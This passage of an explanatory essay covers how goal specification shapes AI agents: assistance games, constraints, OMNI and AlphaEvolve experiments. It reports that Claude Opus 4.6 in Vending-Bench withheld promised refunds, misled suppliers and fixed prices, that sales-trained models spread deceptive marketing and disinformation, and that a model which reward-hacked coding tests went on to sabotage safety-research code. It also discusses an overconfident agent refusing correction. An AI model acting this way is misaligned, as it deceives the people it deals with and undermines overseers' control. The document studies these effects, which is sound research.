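Quantilizing limits an agent's creativity, as an example from Go shows. AlphaGo's network estimated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play its famous move 37. A quantilizer that drew from the best 1% of human play would make that move in at most about one game in a hundred, even if it ranked it as the best move, and it could never make a move that no human would play.

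### Uncertainty about the goal

The agents described so far treat their goal as settled. In an assistance game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed from 2016, the agent's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it doesn't know what those preferences are. It treats the person's instructions, corrections and choices as evidence of them. If someone tells such an agent to make their grandmother smile, it should infer that they don't want it to paralyse her face into a smile.

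This gives the agent a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose it thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the person stops the plan, the result is worth 0.

| What the agent does | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Asks someone who always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 8 |
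| Asks someone who is wrong 40% of the time | 6 | −8 | 3.2 |

Asking a reliable person doubles the agent's expected value, because the person removes the bad outcomes. If the person is wrong more than a third of the time, the agent does better by acting without asking.

The main objection is that the agent holds back only while it is in doubt. If it becomes 99.99% sure that the plan is good, asking a perfect judge adds just 0.002, and a small delay would outweigh that. This is harmless if the agent is right to be so sure. But if its designers gave it a poor model of how behaviour reveals preferences, it can become equally sure of something false and have no reason to accept correction. Creativity also suffers because people have to judge the plans, and they may well reject a strange but excellent idea.

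### Minimum criteria and constraints

A designer can rule out unacceptable results without defining the best one. Soros and Stanley's minimal criterion works this way, because anything that meets it may reproduce. Constraints can also be combined with a score. When AlphaEvolve packed squares into a larger square, any arrangement with overlapping squares scored minus infinity, so no other improvement could offset that.

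Constraints mostly rule out failures that somebody has foreseen. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, the researchers expected AlphaEvolve to exploit rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic by making the cylinders nearly parallel. They prevented this by requiring every contact to lie within a cube 100 units wide. The triangle problem had no such rule until after AlphaEvolve found the flaw.

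Some failures are too dangerous to discover by trial. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one, and how much the search would lose by being this cautious. They suggest a simple test, in which a program must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever running a robot that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the program has to recognise a bad behaviour before it has seen one. A wide safety margin makes this easier but rules out good behaviours near the wall.

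### A learned sense of what is interesting

Open-ended search needs a way to avoid worthless novelty. A simulated agent could spend years learning to collect two stones, then three, then four, and each task would be new. In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced OMNI to address this problem. It measures which tasks the agent is getting better at and uses a language model to judge which of them are interesting, given what the agent can already do. The agent then practises mostly on tasks that meet both criteria.

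Using a language model to judge what is interesting relies on what it has learned from the great deal people have written about what interests them. This judgement restricts variety less than a fixed target would, since it can change as the agent learns.

But the model's learned judgement of what is interesting is a proxy for human judgement, so a search that optimises it hard enough may find tasks that score highly but bore people. The model's selections may also be narrow, as they were when a language model chose the pictures in the rebuilt Picbreeder. OMNI would be safer than an unguided search if the model recognised dangerous tasks as undesirable, but judging whether a task is interesting is different from judging whether it is safe.

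### The same model with a different goal

To learn how much the goal matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the model the same. AlphaEvolve's developers did this several times in small experiments run for other reasons.

In one of them, the scoring also stayed the same. The problem was to find the smallest possible Nikodym set in a finite version of the plane with *q*² points. In a Nikodym set, every point in the plane must have a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly *q* log *q* points. The researchers then reran the experiment and told it that about *q*^(3/2) points could be left out, but not how to do it. AlphaEvolve immediately began to find much smaller sets and eventually reached that figure. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of points left out from about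 94,000 to about a million.

As in SpecBench, the score had more influence than the instruction when researchers gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task was to cover an *n* by *n* grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. The researchers told AlphaEvolve to write a program that worked for every *n*, but scored the program only when *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve learned to produce the best answer for perfect squares, such as 45 tiles for a 36 by 36 grid, where an easy method needs 70, but its results for other sizes were erratic.

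The form of a score can affect a search even when two versions have the same best answer. To arrange seven cylinders so that every pair touched, the researchers scored how far each pair was from touching rather than how many pairs touched. They found that giving partial credit for near misses made the search faster and more successful. In two hours it found an arrangement accurate to within a tiny rounding error.

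Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that encouraging phrases such as "You can do this" also seemed to help, though the team doesn't know why. He gave no measurements to support this.

Training a model to meet a commercial goal can have side effects that its score doesn't measure. In 2025 Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In their headline results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, so the figures may not apply to people, who can remember a seller who cheated them.

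In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business. In a version from early 2026, the agent's instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. Claude Opus 4.6 made a large profit, partly by promising refunds it didn't pay and by misleading suppliers. In a variant with competing machines, it also arranged to fix prices. The phrase "whatever it takes" could easily have encouraged this behaviour, but we can't tell how much it contributed from results under one prompt.

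Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic isolated the effect of wording better in an experiment also published in 2025. They trained a model on coding tasks whose tests it could cheat. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. The researchers then repeated the training with the same reward but added a line telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated in over 99% of cases, but the bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. A likely explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission to cheat.

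Wording therefore affects what a model learns from a reward as well as how it responds to the prompt. This makes agents harder to predict, since two designers who use the same model and reward but different wording could end up with very different agents. Changing the wording is also an easy way for designers to intervene.

### Control and creativity

Researchers disagree about how much inventiveness to give up for control. Sheth and colleagues think making AI open-ended makes it more creative but harder to control. Without a fixed objective, designers have little basis for guiding the agent, and guidance that suited an early version may fail once the agent and its surroundings have changed. Sheth and colleagues therefore want people to keep reassessing a system's safety rather than certify it once.

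Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that want the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The controlled society would probably make much slower progress, while the free one might publish a better way to build a weapon. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement, and they make few confident recommendations.

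Hughes and colleagues argue that a tight goal limits an AI system, which can't go far beyond human knowledge unless it keeps producing discoveries that nobody specified in advance. Stanley and Lehman made a similar case in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They accept that objectives work for modest aims, but argue that the steps towards an ambitious one rarely resemble it, as in the maze where robots had to move away from the goal to reach it. For example, researchers doubted the potential of deep neural networks for many years, and a funding agency that scored projects by their immediate results would have stopped funding work on them.

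AlphaEvolve combines a rigid goal with a varied search, which weakens the case for a trade-off between the two. Its developers found that a run using only the strongest language models could do worse than one that sometimes used cheaper models as well, and they suggest this is because the cheaper models' ideas were more varied, though worse on average. A designer can therefore encourage strange proposals and still apply a strict test to each one. This requires a test that reliably identifies good results, and proposals that are safe to run before anyone knows which are good. Both conditions hold for a problem about points on a grid, but it isn't clear that either holds for an agent that tries out ways to make people happy.

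Stanley and Lehman's argument is strongest where nobody can write the test in advance. AlphaEvolve's score did not reward cubes, and the discovery depended on mathematicians who looked at the program and noticed something they hadn't asked for. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could play a similar role in open-ended search by selecting promising agents, changing the incentives or stopping an agent that causes trouble. In early experiments, combining human choices with novelty search made the search more efficient. But people are slow and expensive, so the researchers also propose replacing them with a trained model of human preferences, which would again give the search a proxy to exploit.
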